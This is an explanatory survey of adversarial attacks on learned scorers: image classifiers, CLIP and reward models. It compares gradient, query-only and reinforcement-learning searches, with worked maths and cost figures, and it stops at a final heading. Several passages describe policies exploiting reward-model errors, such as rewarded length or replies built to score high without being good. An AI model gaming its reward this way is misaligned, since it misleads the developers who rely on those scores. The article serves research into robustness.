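# Gradient, query and reinforcement-learning attacks on learned scorers

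## Three kinds of attacker and what each can see

A learned scorer is a model trained to judge inputs by assigning them numbers. An image classifier, for example, takes a picture and returns a probability for each label it knows. A reward model, another learned scorer, takes a question and a chatbot's answer and returns one number for the answer's quality. Developers train the reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then use its scores to train the chatbot, because asking people about every answer would cost too much.

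A search for high scores tends to find a scorer's mistakes. A fooling input is one that the scorer rates high but an independent check rates low, such as a person looking at the input or a model that the experimenters trust more. Three kinds of search can find such inputs. The first follows the scorer's gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input raises the score fastest. The second uses only the scorer's outputs for the inputs submitted to it. The third trains another model, called a policy, to produce inputs that score well, which is how developers train chatbots on reward models with reinforcement learning (RL).

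### Why an optimiser counts as an attacker

The best-known fooling inputs come from people who set out to find them. Nicholas Carlini, a computer-security researcher, shows one in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. A classifier recognises a photo of a tabby cat with 88% confidence, then labels it guacamole with 99% confidence after a change to the pixels that people can hardly notice. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) adopts a definition that requires an attacker to have designed the input to cause a mistake, whereas whether something is a fooling input depends only on the two ratings.

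The search is also the same whether or not anyone intends an attack. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes a machine-learning system as having an "adversarial relationship with its reward function". Training favours whatever raises the reward, including exploits of its errors, and the reward function is usually fixed, so it cannot adapt in response.

Selection alone is enough to make a score overstate quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) works through a case in which the score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. The expected gain in quality is then the gain in score multiplied by Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)). If the two variances are equal, an answer that scores 2 points above average has an expected quality only 1 point above average, and the other point is noise.

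In that simple case quality still rises with the score, but more slowly. Quality can fall if the scorer's errors grow outside its training data. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on data where longer answers were always better. The model may come to reward length itself, and an optimiser can then make answers longer than is useful. They treat active manipulation of the scorer by a policy as a separate category, and expected none in their experiments because the models were too weak for it.

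Carlini argues for studying deliberate attacks even where nobody expects an attacker, because they estimate the worst case. If a good deliberate search covers at least the inputs that chance could produce and cannot make a model fail, the model will not fail by chance either. A successful attack does not show that ordinary training would also find a failure, because a gradient search may find a fooling input that no policy in ordinary training would ever write. How often that happens has to be tested by experiment.

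### Access to the scorer

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, sort attacks on classifiers into four levels by the information they use, and *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) uses the same four.

An attacker with white-box access knows the scorer's weights. They can run the network forwards to get the score, then backwards once to get the gradient, which shows how much the score would change if any given pixel changed a little.

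An attacker with score access submits an input and reads back the probabilities or the reward. The attacker can estimate the gradient from the scores of many nearby inputs, or try random changes and keep the ones that help. Commercial services often return scores for only the few most likely labels, so the attacker sees more than the top label but less than the full set of scores.

An attacker with decision access sees only the winning label, which is all that Brendel and colleagues' Boundary Attack needs. The attack starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong, such as random noise, and moves towards the photo under attack. At each step, it tries a small random change that keeps the distance to the photo the same, then moves slightly towards the photo. If the label is still wrong, the attack keeps the new image. Otherwise, it goes back to the old one.

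A transfer attack can work without querying the target. The attacker trains or downloads a substitute model, uses gradients to attack it, and submits the result to the target. This works because inputs that fool one model often fool another trained on similar data. The attacker needs similar data or a ready-made model instead of queries, so transfer can't simply be ranked as a weaker form of access than seeing the target's decisions.

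Attackers with less information usually have weaker attacks. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 attacks that don't use the target's weights, reports that with 10,000 queries the best label-only attack succeeds 20% of the time, while attacks that read the full list of scores almost always succeed. But extra information helps only if the attack can use it well, and nobody had yet found a good way to use the winning label's confidence. When Suya and colleagues built an attack that reads both the label and its confidence, it mostly did worse than an existing attack that reads the label alone.

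### Changing the input and changing the policy

White-box attacks and RL both compute gradients, and the shared word hides the main difference between them. Write s(x) for the score of an input x. A white-box attack leaves the scorer alone and moves the input uphill:

x ← x + η · ∇ₓ s(x)

Here ∇ₓ s(x) is the gradient of the score with respect to the input, and η is the step size. Ordinary training applies the same kind of procedure to the model's weights.

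RL has no single input to move. A policy πθ, with weights θ, assigns a probability to every output it could produce, and training changes θ so that the average score goes up. Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015), in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, set out the standard estimator:

∇θ E[s(x)] = E[ s(x) · ∇θ log πθ(x) ]

The right-hand side describes an update that samples an output x from the policy, finds the change to the weights that would make x more likely, and applies that change in proportion to the score x received. The update uses the score s(x) but not its gradient, so the score can be discontinuous or come from a black box, as *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) also points out. In terms of access, RL is therefore a score-query attacker, even when the developer has the reward model's weights on the same machine, because this update doesn't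 use them.

Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*, describe GRPO, a widely used RL method for language models. The policy writes a group of replies to one prompt, and the scorer grades each reply. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each grade and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes replies that scored above the average more likely and those below it less likely. If all the replies get the same grade, the differences are zero and the policy learns nothing from the scores on that prompt.

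RL can only reinforce replies that the policy samples. Suppose each sample has a one-in-a-million chance of being a particular reply that fools the scorer, and a training run samples 100,000 replies. If the policy didn't change during training, the chance of that reply appearing at least once would be about one in ten. A white-box search doesn't depend on that probability, because it needs only a gradient to follow from wherever it starts.

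The barrier is weaker than this example suggests, because all replies depend on the same weights. Making a slightly flattering reply more likely can also make a very flattering one more likely, and after thousands of updates the policy may write replies it would almost never have written at the start. For that to happen, the intermediate replies must score well enough for training to keep moving in that direction.

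Learning without the slope is also noisy. Schulman and colleagues note that the variance of the estimator increases, often linearly, with the number of dimensions in what the policy samples. They compare it with the pathwise estimator, which uses the slope of the score but requires the output to be a smooth function of the weights and some random noise, so that the scorer's gradient can pass through the output into the policy's weights. An image generator can meet this condition. A language model doesn't, because it picks each token (a word or piece of a word) from a fixed list, so its output can't change smoothly.

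Asadulaev and colleagues show that if outputs were continuous and the policy sampled them by adding noise to a mean, the RL update would match the pathwise one in expectation. Sampling would then recover the slope of the reward, averaged over the region the policy samples from. They argue that something similar holds approximately for real text, because gradients flow between positions through the policy's own layers. But in their equations for text, the grade is still a plain number that multiplies the policy's gradient, so their argument doesn't give RL access to the inside of the scorer.

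A deliberate attacker can also use RL. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) describes a policy trained solely to write replies that a target reward model scores highly even though they fall outside the range of text it can score reliably.

### Three costs

Forward and backward passes measure computation. Brendel and colleagues counted them for attacks on ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, averaging over 20 images. They also measured how much each attack had to change a picture, as a median over 250 images:

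| Attack | Access | Forward passes | Backward passes | Median squared change per pixel value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | gradient | about 7 | about 37 | 0.75 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Carlini & Wagner | gradient | 16,000 | 16,000 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Boundary Attack | decisions only | 1,200,000 | 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |

Because it used gradients, DeepFool needed less than a ten-thousandth of the computation that the Boundary Attack did. The Carlini & Wagner attack also used gradients, but it ended with larger changes to the input than the Boundary Attack, which used only labels.

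The number of queries measures how much an attacker uses a scorer that someone else runs. The owner has to run a forward pass for each query, but the attacker is more likely to be limited by a cap on requests, the bill, or the risk that the owner notices.

The remaining cost is drift. KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved from its reference policy, the model from which training started:

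KL(π ‖ ρ) = Σ π(x) · ln( π(x) / ρ(x) )

The sum runs over all possible outputs, π(x) is the trained policy's probability of x, and ρ(x) is the reference policy's. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Suppose the reference policy gives a reply with probability 0.001, and training raises this to 0.5 while all other replies shrink in proportion. The divergence is 0.5 · ln(0.5 / 0.001) + 0.5 · ln(0.5 / 0.999), or about 2.76 nats. If the reply had started at one in a million, the same rise to 0.5 would have given a divergence of about 6.2 nats. The divergence is larger for rarer replies, but it grows only with the logarithm of their rarity. During RL, developers often subtract a penalty proportional to this divergence, called the KL penalty, from the reward.

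These quantities can't be converted into one another. An attack on a single photo involves no policy, so it has no KL divergence. A text x can be assigned one, because a policy that always writes x has a KL divergence of −ln ρ(x) nats from the reference policy ρ, but we can't infer from that value how many passes someone needed to find the text.

An attack can also make many queries while producing only a small KL divergence. Gao and colleagues tested best-of-n, which draws n replies and keeps the one with the highest score. Their largest n was 60,000, which takes 60,000 calls to the scorer but amounts to only about 10 nats. RL in the same set-up needed far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the replies and to make them worse. They conclude that KL is a poor way to compare the amount of optimisation between methods, since a policy can drift in directions unrelated to the score, and a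 small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour a great deal.

### Feasible sets, inductive bias and fair comparison

The feasible set contains the inputs that the rules let an attacker produce. Gilmer and colleagues describe a range of rules. The strictest give the attacker a photo it did not choose and allow only changes that no person could detect, while the loosest let it submit anything. A pirate who streams a boxing match past a copyright filter falls between the two. The pirate can crop the picture or film it off a television, because viewers will put up with that, but the match has to stay watchable.

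*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) describes the simpler setup used in most image research. The attacker takes a clean test image and adds a change no larger than some size ε. Researchers choose ε small enough that the true class stays the same, so nobody has to check it independently. This does not work for text, where one word can reverse the meaning of a reply. Experiments on reward models therefore need a separate judge. A KL penalty does not define a set of allowed replies either. It penalizes drift across the whole distribution but does not rule out any particular reply that the reference policy could have written.

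Two optimisers with the same feasible set can still find different inputs, because each has an inductive bias, a tendency to reach some high-scoring inputs before others. This bias comes from the optimiser's starting point, its encoding of the input and its update rule. Gradient attacks on images usually start from the clean photo and move away until the label flips. The Boundary Attack starts from an image that is already misclassified and moves towards the clean photo. In one of Brendel and colleagues' runs, it started from a picture of a dalmatian and moved towards a photo of a tiger cat. After about 10,000 queries, people saw only a cat, while the classifier still returned dalmatian. If both attacks are interrupted early, the gradient attack leaves a cat that the classifier still labels correctly, while the Boundary Attack leaves an obviously altered picture. A policy in RL starts from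 its reference policy, so the errors it finds first tend to be reachable from fluent, ordinary text.

A fair comparison of optimisers needs the same scorer, feasible set and success criterion. Access must also match if the claim is that one method is better than another, but it may differ if the experiment is about access. Suya and colleagues describe a comparison where access differed. The published attack ODS-RGF, which used four substitute models, averaged 1,242 queries, against 2,317 for the older Square Attack, which used none. Suya and colleagues then gave the Square Attack the same four models, first trying inputs that fooled the substitutes and querying further only where those failed. Its average fell to 117.

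The attacker's goal and the changes it is allowed to make matter just as much. Causing any wrong label is much easier than causing a chosen one, and transfer attacks that nearly always succeed on ordinary classifiers can drop below 60% success when the permitted change is half as large. Mismatched conditions can be harder to spot with text. For example, a search that may append any 100 tokens to a reply and a policy that must write the whole reply choose from different sets of possible replies, and that difference alone could explain a gap between their success rates.

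## Evolution and gradient ascent on one image classifier

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) describes three searches of the same two image classifiers, each of which produced a different kind of fooling image. LeNet, the smaller network, was trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. AlexNet was trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes such as "starfish" and "baseball". AlexNet's first guess was wrong on 42.6% of photographs, which was respectable then but would be poor now.

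The feasible set contained every possible image, since the searches did not have to stay close to any photograph. Nguyen and colleagues had hoped that searching for high scores would produce recognisable digits and objects, and had not set out to fool the networks. They judged by eye whether an image matched its label, without a panel of raters.

### Three ways to search

Two of the searches used evolution, which needs only the classifier's scores. The algorithm, MAP-Elites, stores the best image found so far for each class. It picks a stored image at random, makes a slightly altered copy and runs the copy through the classifier, which returns a score for every class. The copy replaces the stored image of any class for which it scores higher. An image evolved for one class can therefore become the starting point for another.

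The first evolutionary search stored each image as a list of pixel values, which the paper calls a direct encoding. An ImageNet picture of 256 by 256 pixels needs 196,608 numbers, all of which started at random values. Each number had a 10% chance of changing in a copy, and this chance halved every 1,000 generations. The numbers changed independently, so nothing made neighbouring pixels change together.

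The second search stored each image as a small network that draws it, called a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN). The network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns a colour, so running it at every position produces a whole picture. Each node applies a simple function. A Gaussian returns the same value for x and −x, so feeding it the horizontal coordinate can make the left and right halves mirror each other. A sine produces repetition. Evolution altered the weights, functions and connections, starting from networks with no hidden nodes, so simple patterns came first. A single mutation can change the whole picture in a coordinated way.

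CPPNs can draw recognisable things. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) describes the website Picbreeder, where people looked at 15 CPPN images at a time and chose the ones they liked as parents of the next generation. They bred a skull, a butterfly and an apple this way. AlexNet's top label for a Picbreeder image was often related to the name its breeder had given it. The encoding's limits alone therefore don't explain why a CPPN search ends in unrecognisable images.

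The third search used white-box access. It started from the average of the ImageNet photographs plus a little noise, computed the gradient of one class's probability with respect to every pixel, and repeatedly adjusted the pixels to raise that probability until it reached 99.99%.

### Scores on digits and photographs

On MNIST, raw-pixel evolution took fewer than 50 generations to produce images that LeNet assigned to each digit class with at least 99.99% confidence, and CPPN evolution took only a few. By generation 200, median confidence was 99.99% for both encodings. The raw-pixel images looked like static, while the CPPN images contained strokes and bars, often a vertical bar for a 1 and a horizontal bar in the lower half for a 2.

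ImageNet separated the methods:

| Search | Access | Generations | Median confidence | Typical image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw-pixel evolution | scores | 20,000 | 21.59% | static |
| CPPN evolution | scores | 5,000 | 88.11% | regular, often repeated patterns |
| Gradient ascent | gradient | none | 99.99% on 20 example classes | mostly unrecognisable textures |

Raw-pixel evolution reached 99% confidence in only 45 of the 1,000 classes. CPPN evolution found high-confidence images for most classes in a quarter as many generations. Its median confidence was close to the 86.7% that AlexNet gave to real photographs it classified correctly. Both evolutionary searches used the same algorithm and had the same access, so the gap between them comes from the encoding. The gap between raw-pixel evolution and gradient ascent is harder to interpret because they differed in both starting images and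 access, and the gradient result covers only 20 classes.

CPPN evolution did worst on dogs and cats, which each have many classes in ImageNet. Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations, but the experiment can't show which is right. AlexNet had more training images of these animals, which may have made it harder to fool. Alternatively, an image that raises the score for one breed of spaniel may also raise the scores for other spaniels, and since the probabilities must add up to one, no single breed gets a high score.

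Many CPPN images contained features of their class. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. When the experimenters erased some of the repeated elements by hand, confidence often fell a little, so the extra copies had been raising the score. The experimenters suggested that the network had learned parts and textures more than the overall shape of objects.

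Their main explanation was that a classifier learns only to separate its classes. It doesn't estimate how likely an image is to occur, so the region it labels "baseball" can extend far beyond images that resemble a photograph of one. They also tested images evolved against one AlexNet on a second AlexNet trained from a different random start. The two networks gave the same top label to about 64% of the images, but both had at least 99% confidence in that label for only 6%.

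### Raw pixels with a larger budget

Raw-pixel evolution's poor result on ImageNet turned out to depend on how long it ran. Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, repeated both evolutionary attacks on AlexNet and two later classifiers, first at the original scale and then with 50,000 queries per class. The larger runs also used a bigger population. These are the median confidences:

| Classifier | CPPN, 2,000 queries | CPPN, 50,000 queries | Raw pixels, 8,000 queries | Raw pixels, 50,000 queries |
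|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90.8% | 99.2% | 25.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 51.6% | 81.8% | 28.7% | 79.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.5% | 92.4% | 95.1% | 99.5% |

Running raw-pixel evolution with about six times as many queries raised AlexNet's median confidence in the resulting images from about a quarter to near certainty. The 2014 search had stopped before finding this high-scoring static. The encoding affected how soon a search succeeded and what its images looked like, but fooling images existed regardless.

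Which encoding is faster also depends on the classifier. On ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, raw pixels, which produce static, did better than CPPNs even at equal budgets. The patterns that CPPNs produce worked better on the older network, so whether a search's inductive bias is good or bad depends on the scorer. ViT-B/16 dates from 2020, and these results do not show how the strongest image models of 2026 would respond.

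Gupta and colleagues then tried a simpler search, also called SPOOF. It starts from a black image, changes one colour value of one random pixel, and keeps the change if the target class's probability rises. After 50,000 queries it reached a median of 98.0% on ResNet-50, having altered about 1.25% of the pixels. The result is a nearly black picture with scattered dots. This search had the same access and pixel encoding as raw-pixel evolution, but it produced quite different images because it used a different starting image and a different rule for accepting changes. The starting image alone also affected the results, with SPOOF doing best from a black canvas and worst from random noise. Earlier query attacks on photographs had reduced the number of queries by exploiting the structure of images.

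### Adding a prior to gradient ascent

Gradient ascent on a classifier can also produce pictures that people recognise. Researchers who want to know what a network has learned use it this way, under the name feature visualisation, and they add an image prior, a preference for some images over others that doesn't come from the classifier. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, write the update as:

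x ← x + ε₁ · ∂a(x)/∂x − ε₂ · ∂R(x)/∂x

Here a(x) is the network's output for the target class, R(x) is a penalty on unnatural images, and ε₁ and ε₂ are step sizes. R might add up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so that static gets a large penalty.

The same survey gives a probabilistic reading. The joint probability of an image and a label is p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x), and its logarithm is a sum:

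log p(x, y) = log p(x) + log p(y|x)

The classifier estimates the probability of a label given an image, but not how likely the image itself is. Plain gradient ascent on the classifier therefore treats all images as equally likely. Adding a prior over images corrects this, though only roughly. The KL penalty in reinforcement learning has a similar effect, with the reference policy as the prior.

Even crude priors helped in the 2014 experiments. Shrinking the image slightly towards the ImageNet average at every step made objects more recognisable, and average confidence was still 98.6%. Adding blur made some pictures clearer, but with the strongest blur many classes never reached 99% confidence. These penalties mostly affect local detail, so a search for "bell pepper" would still scatter several shiny green pieces of pepper over the image instead of producing a whole one.

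Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, replaced the hand-made penalty with a trained image generator. The generator turns a code of 4,096 numbers into a picture resembling an ImageNet photograph. The search sends the gradient back through the classifier to the picture, then through the generator to the code, and changes only the code. For classes such as table lamp and lipstick, this produced nearly realistic images of a single coherent object. The result counted against the 2014 suggestion about parts and textures, since the classifier had evidently learned a good deal about whole objects.

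The generator alone might have supplied that structure. To check, they trained new classifiers on 1,000 ordinary classes and 1,000 altered ones, in which the photographs had shuffled quarters, swapped colour channels or blur. The same generator then produced cut-up, miscoloured or blurred objects for the altered classes, so much of the structure came from the classifier. The check has limits, because the generator had learned to reconstruct photographs from the features of an AlexNet-like network, and image quality fell when they used it on classifiers with other designs. They also found no correlation between how strongly an image activated the target and how recognisable it was, so they could not have picked out the recognisable images by score alone.

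More recently, Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, produced recognisable pictures without training a generator. They used CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a caption. Ordinary gradient ascent on pixels gave noise-like patterns. They then represented the image as a sum of layers at resolutions from 1×1 to 224×224 and optimised all the layers together, scoring randomly shifted and slightly noisy copies. After 100 steps, this produced coherent scenes from captions about an Icelandic eruption and Cambridge on a winter night. Neither the layers nor the altered copies were enough alone. The layers changed which images the search reached first without ruling any out, since the finest layer can represent any image by itself.

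*VITAL* (2025) instead looks for an image whose activations inside the classifier are distributed like those of real photographs, which discourages repeated patterns unless real photographs contain them too. *UNBOX* (2026) searches over text prompts and needs only the classifier's outputs. Language models write a prompt, an image generator draws it, the classifier scores the drawing, and the language models revise the prompt. This search is unlikely to submit static, because the generator draws every candidate from a description.

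### Fooling images for vision-language models

Priors of this kind narrow the search but don't rule out fooling images. In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) looked for one image that CLIP would match to the titles of ten famous paintings at once. CLIP typically gives a painting and its own title a score of about 0.3. Gradient ascent from random noise reached about 0.54 in 1,000 steps. Gradient ascent from an existing picture, with a limit on how much each pixel could change, reached about 0.46, and the result still looked fairly natural.

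Freiberger and colleagues' third search used evolution on the codes of a pretrained image decoder instead of on pixels. It ran for 18,000 rounds of about 31 candidates, or some 560,000 scored images, and reached a score of about 0.33, which still matched or beat the real paintings. They attribute the lower score to the decoder's smaller search space and the lack of a gradient, but the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. Gradient search also fooled BLIP and SigLIP, two newer models of the same general type.

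Ordinary CLIP models have remained vulnerable. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports that gradient search from a grey image produces uninterpretable pictures when the encoder has had no special robustness training. *FoCLIP* (2025) raised CLIP's score by 27.3% on average while trying to keep the pictures looking good. Turning those pictures grey cut their scores by 63.2%, compared with 8.5% for unaltered images. Much of the gain therefore depended on fine colour differences and was easy to detect.

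Evidence on chatbots that answer questions about pictures is thinner. *Towards a Systematic Evaluation of Hallucinations in Large-Vision Language Models* (2024) showed such models random noise. Direct questions about objects that weren't there mostly didn't mislead them, but they did badly on harder questions. Nobody had optimised that noise against the models, so it was a much weaker test than the one AlexNet failed.

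### Training on the fooling images

An obvious defence is to train the classifier on the images that fool it. Nguyen and colleagues added an eleventh class to MNIST, filled it with 6,000 CPPN images and trained a new network. They evolved fresh images against that network, added 1,000 of them to the class and trained again, repeating the process until they had 15 networks. Evolution still produced images that fooled all of them. Median confidence in these images fell to 72.5% on the fourth network but returned to 99.15% on the fifteenth, when fooling images made up about a quarter of the training set.

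The defence worked much better on ImageNet. A second network was trained with 9,000 CPPN images added as a 1,001st class, about seven times the size of an ordinary class. Its median confidence in newly evolved CPPN images was 11.7%, down from 88.1% for the first network. Part of the reason was that the second network had learned to recognise the drawing style. Given 70 recognisable images from Picbreeder, which also uses CPPNs, it put 45 in the added class. Recognising the style would protect the network against CPPN evolution but might not help against static or gradient-made textures, which this experiment did not test.

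Gupta and colleagues saw far less protection for AlexNet, where the CPPN median fell only from 90.8% to 84.0%, but they retrained just the final layer, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Their clearest success was on ResNet-50, where retraining on static cut raw-pixel evolution's score from 79.5% to 2.6%. Retraining ResNet-50 on SPOOF's sparse dots gave no such protection, and SPOOF reached 99.7% with three times the original query budget.

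Freiberger and colleagues tried a defence that needed no fooling images. CLIP turns images and captions into lists of numbers and compares them, but the image lists and caption lists occupy separate regions, and a fooling image can exploit the gap. Moving the regions closer together made the existing attacks almost useless. The noise-based image, which had outscored 99.9% of the real photographs in its 25 target classes, now outscored only 3.2%. But when they ran the same gradient search on the altered model, the new image outscored 63.2%.

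## Attacking ImageNet classifiers by queries alone

The evolutionary searches on AlexNet could submit any picture. Most query attacks follow a stricter rule, common in image research, that lets the attacker change each colour value in a correctly labelled photograph by no more than a small limit ε. On a scale from 0 to 1, the usual limit for ImageNet photographs is 0.05, or about 13 of the 256 levels in an ordinary image file. An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce one particular label.

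### The white-box baseline

Researchers measure other attacks against projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) put forward as the strongest attack that uses only gradients. Write L(x, y) for the classifier's loss on an image x with true label y, a number that rises as the probability of y falls. Each step of PGD is then:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)) )

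The sign function turns every component of the gradient into +1 or −1, so each colour value moves by the same amount α in whichever direction raises the loss. Π then clips any value that has moved more than ε from the original photograph. PGD takes steps smaller than ε and computes a new gradient after each because the loss is not a linear function of the pixels. If it were, one step of size ε would be the best possible attack.

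*Finite Gaussian Neurons* (2023) reports that the original PGD experiments used 7 to 100 steps, each requiring one forward and one backward pass. The 2017 paper also describes starting PGD from 100,000 random points around a single image. The runs ended at similar maxima, which is the main evidence that PGD does not miss nearby inputs that would fool the model much better. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

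### Recovering a direction from scores

An attacker who sees only scores can measure the slope for one colour value at a time. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, did this by raising and lowering a value slightly and comparing the two scores:

∂f/∂xᵢ ≈ ( f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ) ) / 2h

Here eᵢ stands for a change to value i alone, and h is small. Inception v3, a standard ImageNet classifier, takes images of 299×299×3, or 268,203 values, so one full gradient requires 536,406 queries. At 20 milliseconds per query, a single PGD step takes about three hours.

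ZOO avoids this by changing values one at a time or in small batches, as soon as it has measured them. It also searches over a coarser version of the change and samples the more important pixels first. Chen and colleagues report success close to that of the white-box Carlini & Wagner attack, but an ImageNet attack still took hundreds of thousands of queries.

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, changed all the values at once instead. Their method, natural evolution strategies (NES), adds random noise to the photograph, subtracts the same noise from another copy, and compares the scores:

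ĝ = (1 / 2nσ) · Σ [ P(x + σuᵢ) − P(x − σuᵢ) ] · uᵢ

P is the probability of the label the attacker wants, each uᵢ is an image-sized array of Gaussian noise, σ sets its strength, and n is the number of pairs. The estimate moves towards noise patterns that raised the probability when added. The attack then takes an ordinary PGD step using the sign of ĝ.

The derivation of NES uses the same identity as the standard reinforcement-learning estimator. NES treats noisy copies of one photograph as samples from a policy and estimates how to shift the policy to raise its average score. The policy is noise centered on the photograph, so shifting the policy means changing the photograph's pixels.

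In a targeted attack on Inception v3 with ε = 0.05, NES succeeded on 99.2% of 1,000 photographs, with a median of 11,550 queries, or about 230 steps of 50 queries each. The same researchers then hid most of the classifier's output. With only the top label and its probability, the attack succeeded 93.6% of the time, with a median of 49,624 queries. With only the top label, it succeeded on 90 of 100 photographs, but the median rose to 2.7 million queries.

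Ilyas and colleagues cite a commercial image service that charged $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500. At that price, the three median query counts would cost about $22, $113 and $6,500. Ilyas and colleagues also attacked Google Cloud Vision, a real service that returns scores for only some labels. With a limit of 0.1, they made it label a photograph of skiers "dog" with a score of 91%.

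### How good the direction is

A linear scorer shows how much direction the attacker gets for a given number of probes. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of the d colour values, s(x) = w·x. The gradient is then w everywhere, and scaling w to length 1 loses nothing. Each probe uᵢ contains d independent standard normal numbers, and the change in score along it reveals aᵢ = uᵢ·w exactly. The NES estimate from n probes is:

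ĝ = (1/n) · Σ aᵢuᵢ

The cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is (ĝ·w) / |ĝ|. The numerator is (1/n) · Σ aᵢ², which has mean 1 because each aᵢ is standard normal.

The squared length of the estimate is a double sum:

|ĝ|² = (1/n²) · Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢaⱼ(uᵢ·uⱼ)

In the n terms where i = j, the quantity to average is a²|u|². The squared length |u|² consists of a² plus the squares of d − 1 other independent normal numbers, so the average is E[a⁴] + (d − 1)·E[a²] = 3 + d − 1 = d + 2. In the n(n − 1) terms where i ≠ j, the probes are independent and E[au] = w, so each term averages w·w = 1. Adding these up gives:

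E|ĝ|² = [ n(d + 2) + n(n − 1) ] / n² = (n + d + 1) / n

Dividing 1 by the square root of this gives the typical cosine:

cos(ĝ, w) ≈ √( n / (n + d + 1) )

A 224×224×3 image has d = 150,528 dimensions. With 100 probes, the cosine between the estimated and true gradients is about 0.026, an angle of 88.5 degrees. Reaching a cosine of 0.5 would take about 50,000 probes.

Using a more sophisticated estimator on the same 100 answers wouldn't help. *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) compares NES with least squares, which picks the shortest gradient consistent with every answer. The paper shows that least squares is optimal when the attacker knows nothing about the gradient beforehand. For a linear scorer, least squares projects w onto the space that the probes span. The mean squared cosine is then n/d, which again gives a cosine of about 0.026.

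### Why so poor a direction can still fool a classifier

Shifting an image very slightly in the right direction changes the label an ordinary classifier gives it. For DeepFool on ResNet-50, Brendel and colleagues measured a median change with a length of only 0.11 (the square root of the summed squared changes over all 150,528 values). Query attacks that limit this length, instead of the largest change to any single value, often allow a length of up to 5.

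For a linear scorer, the gain from a step is proportional to the step's length times the cosine of its angle to the gradient. A step of length 5 with a cosine of 0.026 gains as much as a step of length 0.13 along the true gradient, slightly longer than DeepFool needed. The rest of the step is at right angles to the gradient and has no effect on the output. To a person, the step looks like faint noise of about 3 levels in 256. A real classifier is not linear over such a distance, so one step will often fail, but the attacker has a lot of room for error.

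Taking more steps also improves the direction, because the useful parts of the estimates add up while their errors partly cancel. If the gradient stayed fixed, 100 steps of 100 probes each would be as good as 10,000 probes at once, which give a cosine of 0.25 with the true gradient. The gradient changes direction as the image moves, but slowly. In the *Prior Convictions* experiments, the gradients at successive steps typically had a cosine of about 0.9 with each other.

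Attacks that limit the change to each colour value separately need only the sign of each slope. If all the slopes were the same size, 100 probes would get about 51% of the signs right, compared with 50% from guessing. Across 150,528 values, that gives about 3,000 more signs right than wrong, and these all push the score in the same direction.

Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry tested how many gradient signs an attack needs to get right. They gave a one-step attack the correct signs for a random 20% of the values and chose the rest at random, so about 60% were right. With ε = 0.05, the attack still fooled the classifier on more than 60% of 1,000 photographs. Its direction was much better than 100 probes would provide, but it took only one step.

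### Using what is known about images

Least squares is optimal only if every gradient is equally likely. The gradients of image classifiers are more predictable than that, and *Prior Convictions* describes an attack, Bandits, that uses two regularities. Successive gradients are similar, so the previous estimate is a good first guess at the next. Neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar gradient values, so the attack can estimate one value for each tile of pixels.

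Bandits keeps an estimate of the gradient and carries it over from one round to the next. In each round, it forms two directions by adding a random pattern to the estimate and subtracting the same pattern from it. It queries the classifier along both, shifts the estimate towards the better one, and then moves the image along the estimate.

Tiles help because they reduce d in the cosine formula. With tiles of 6×6 pixels, d falls from 150,528 to about 4,200, and 100 probes recover the tiled gradient with a cosine of 0.15. To get the estimate's cosine with the true gradient, this has to be multiplied by the cosine between the tiled and true gradients. If that were 0.5, the final cosine would be 0.076, which would take almost 900 probes to reach without tiles. If it were below about 0.17, tiling would make the estimate worse. A prior about images therefore saves queries only when the scorer's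 gradient fits it.

With at most 10,000 queries per photograph, untargeted attacks on Inception v3 failed on 22.2% of photographs using NES and 4.6% using Bandits. NES took 1,735 queries on average and Bandits took 1,117. These means cover only successful attacks, so succeeding on harder photographs raises an attack's mean. On the photographs where NES succeeded, Bandits averaged 703 queries. The version that reused old guesses but had no tiles averaged 1,781 across all its successes, more than NES, but 1,214 on the photographs where NES succeeded.

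### Random search with squares

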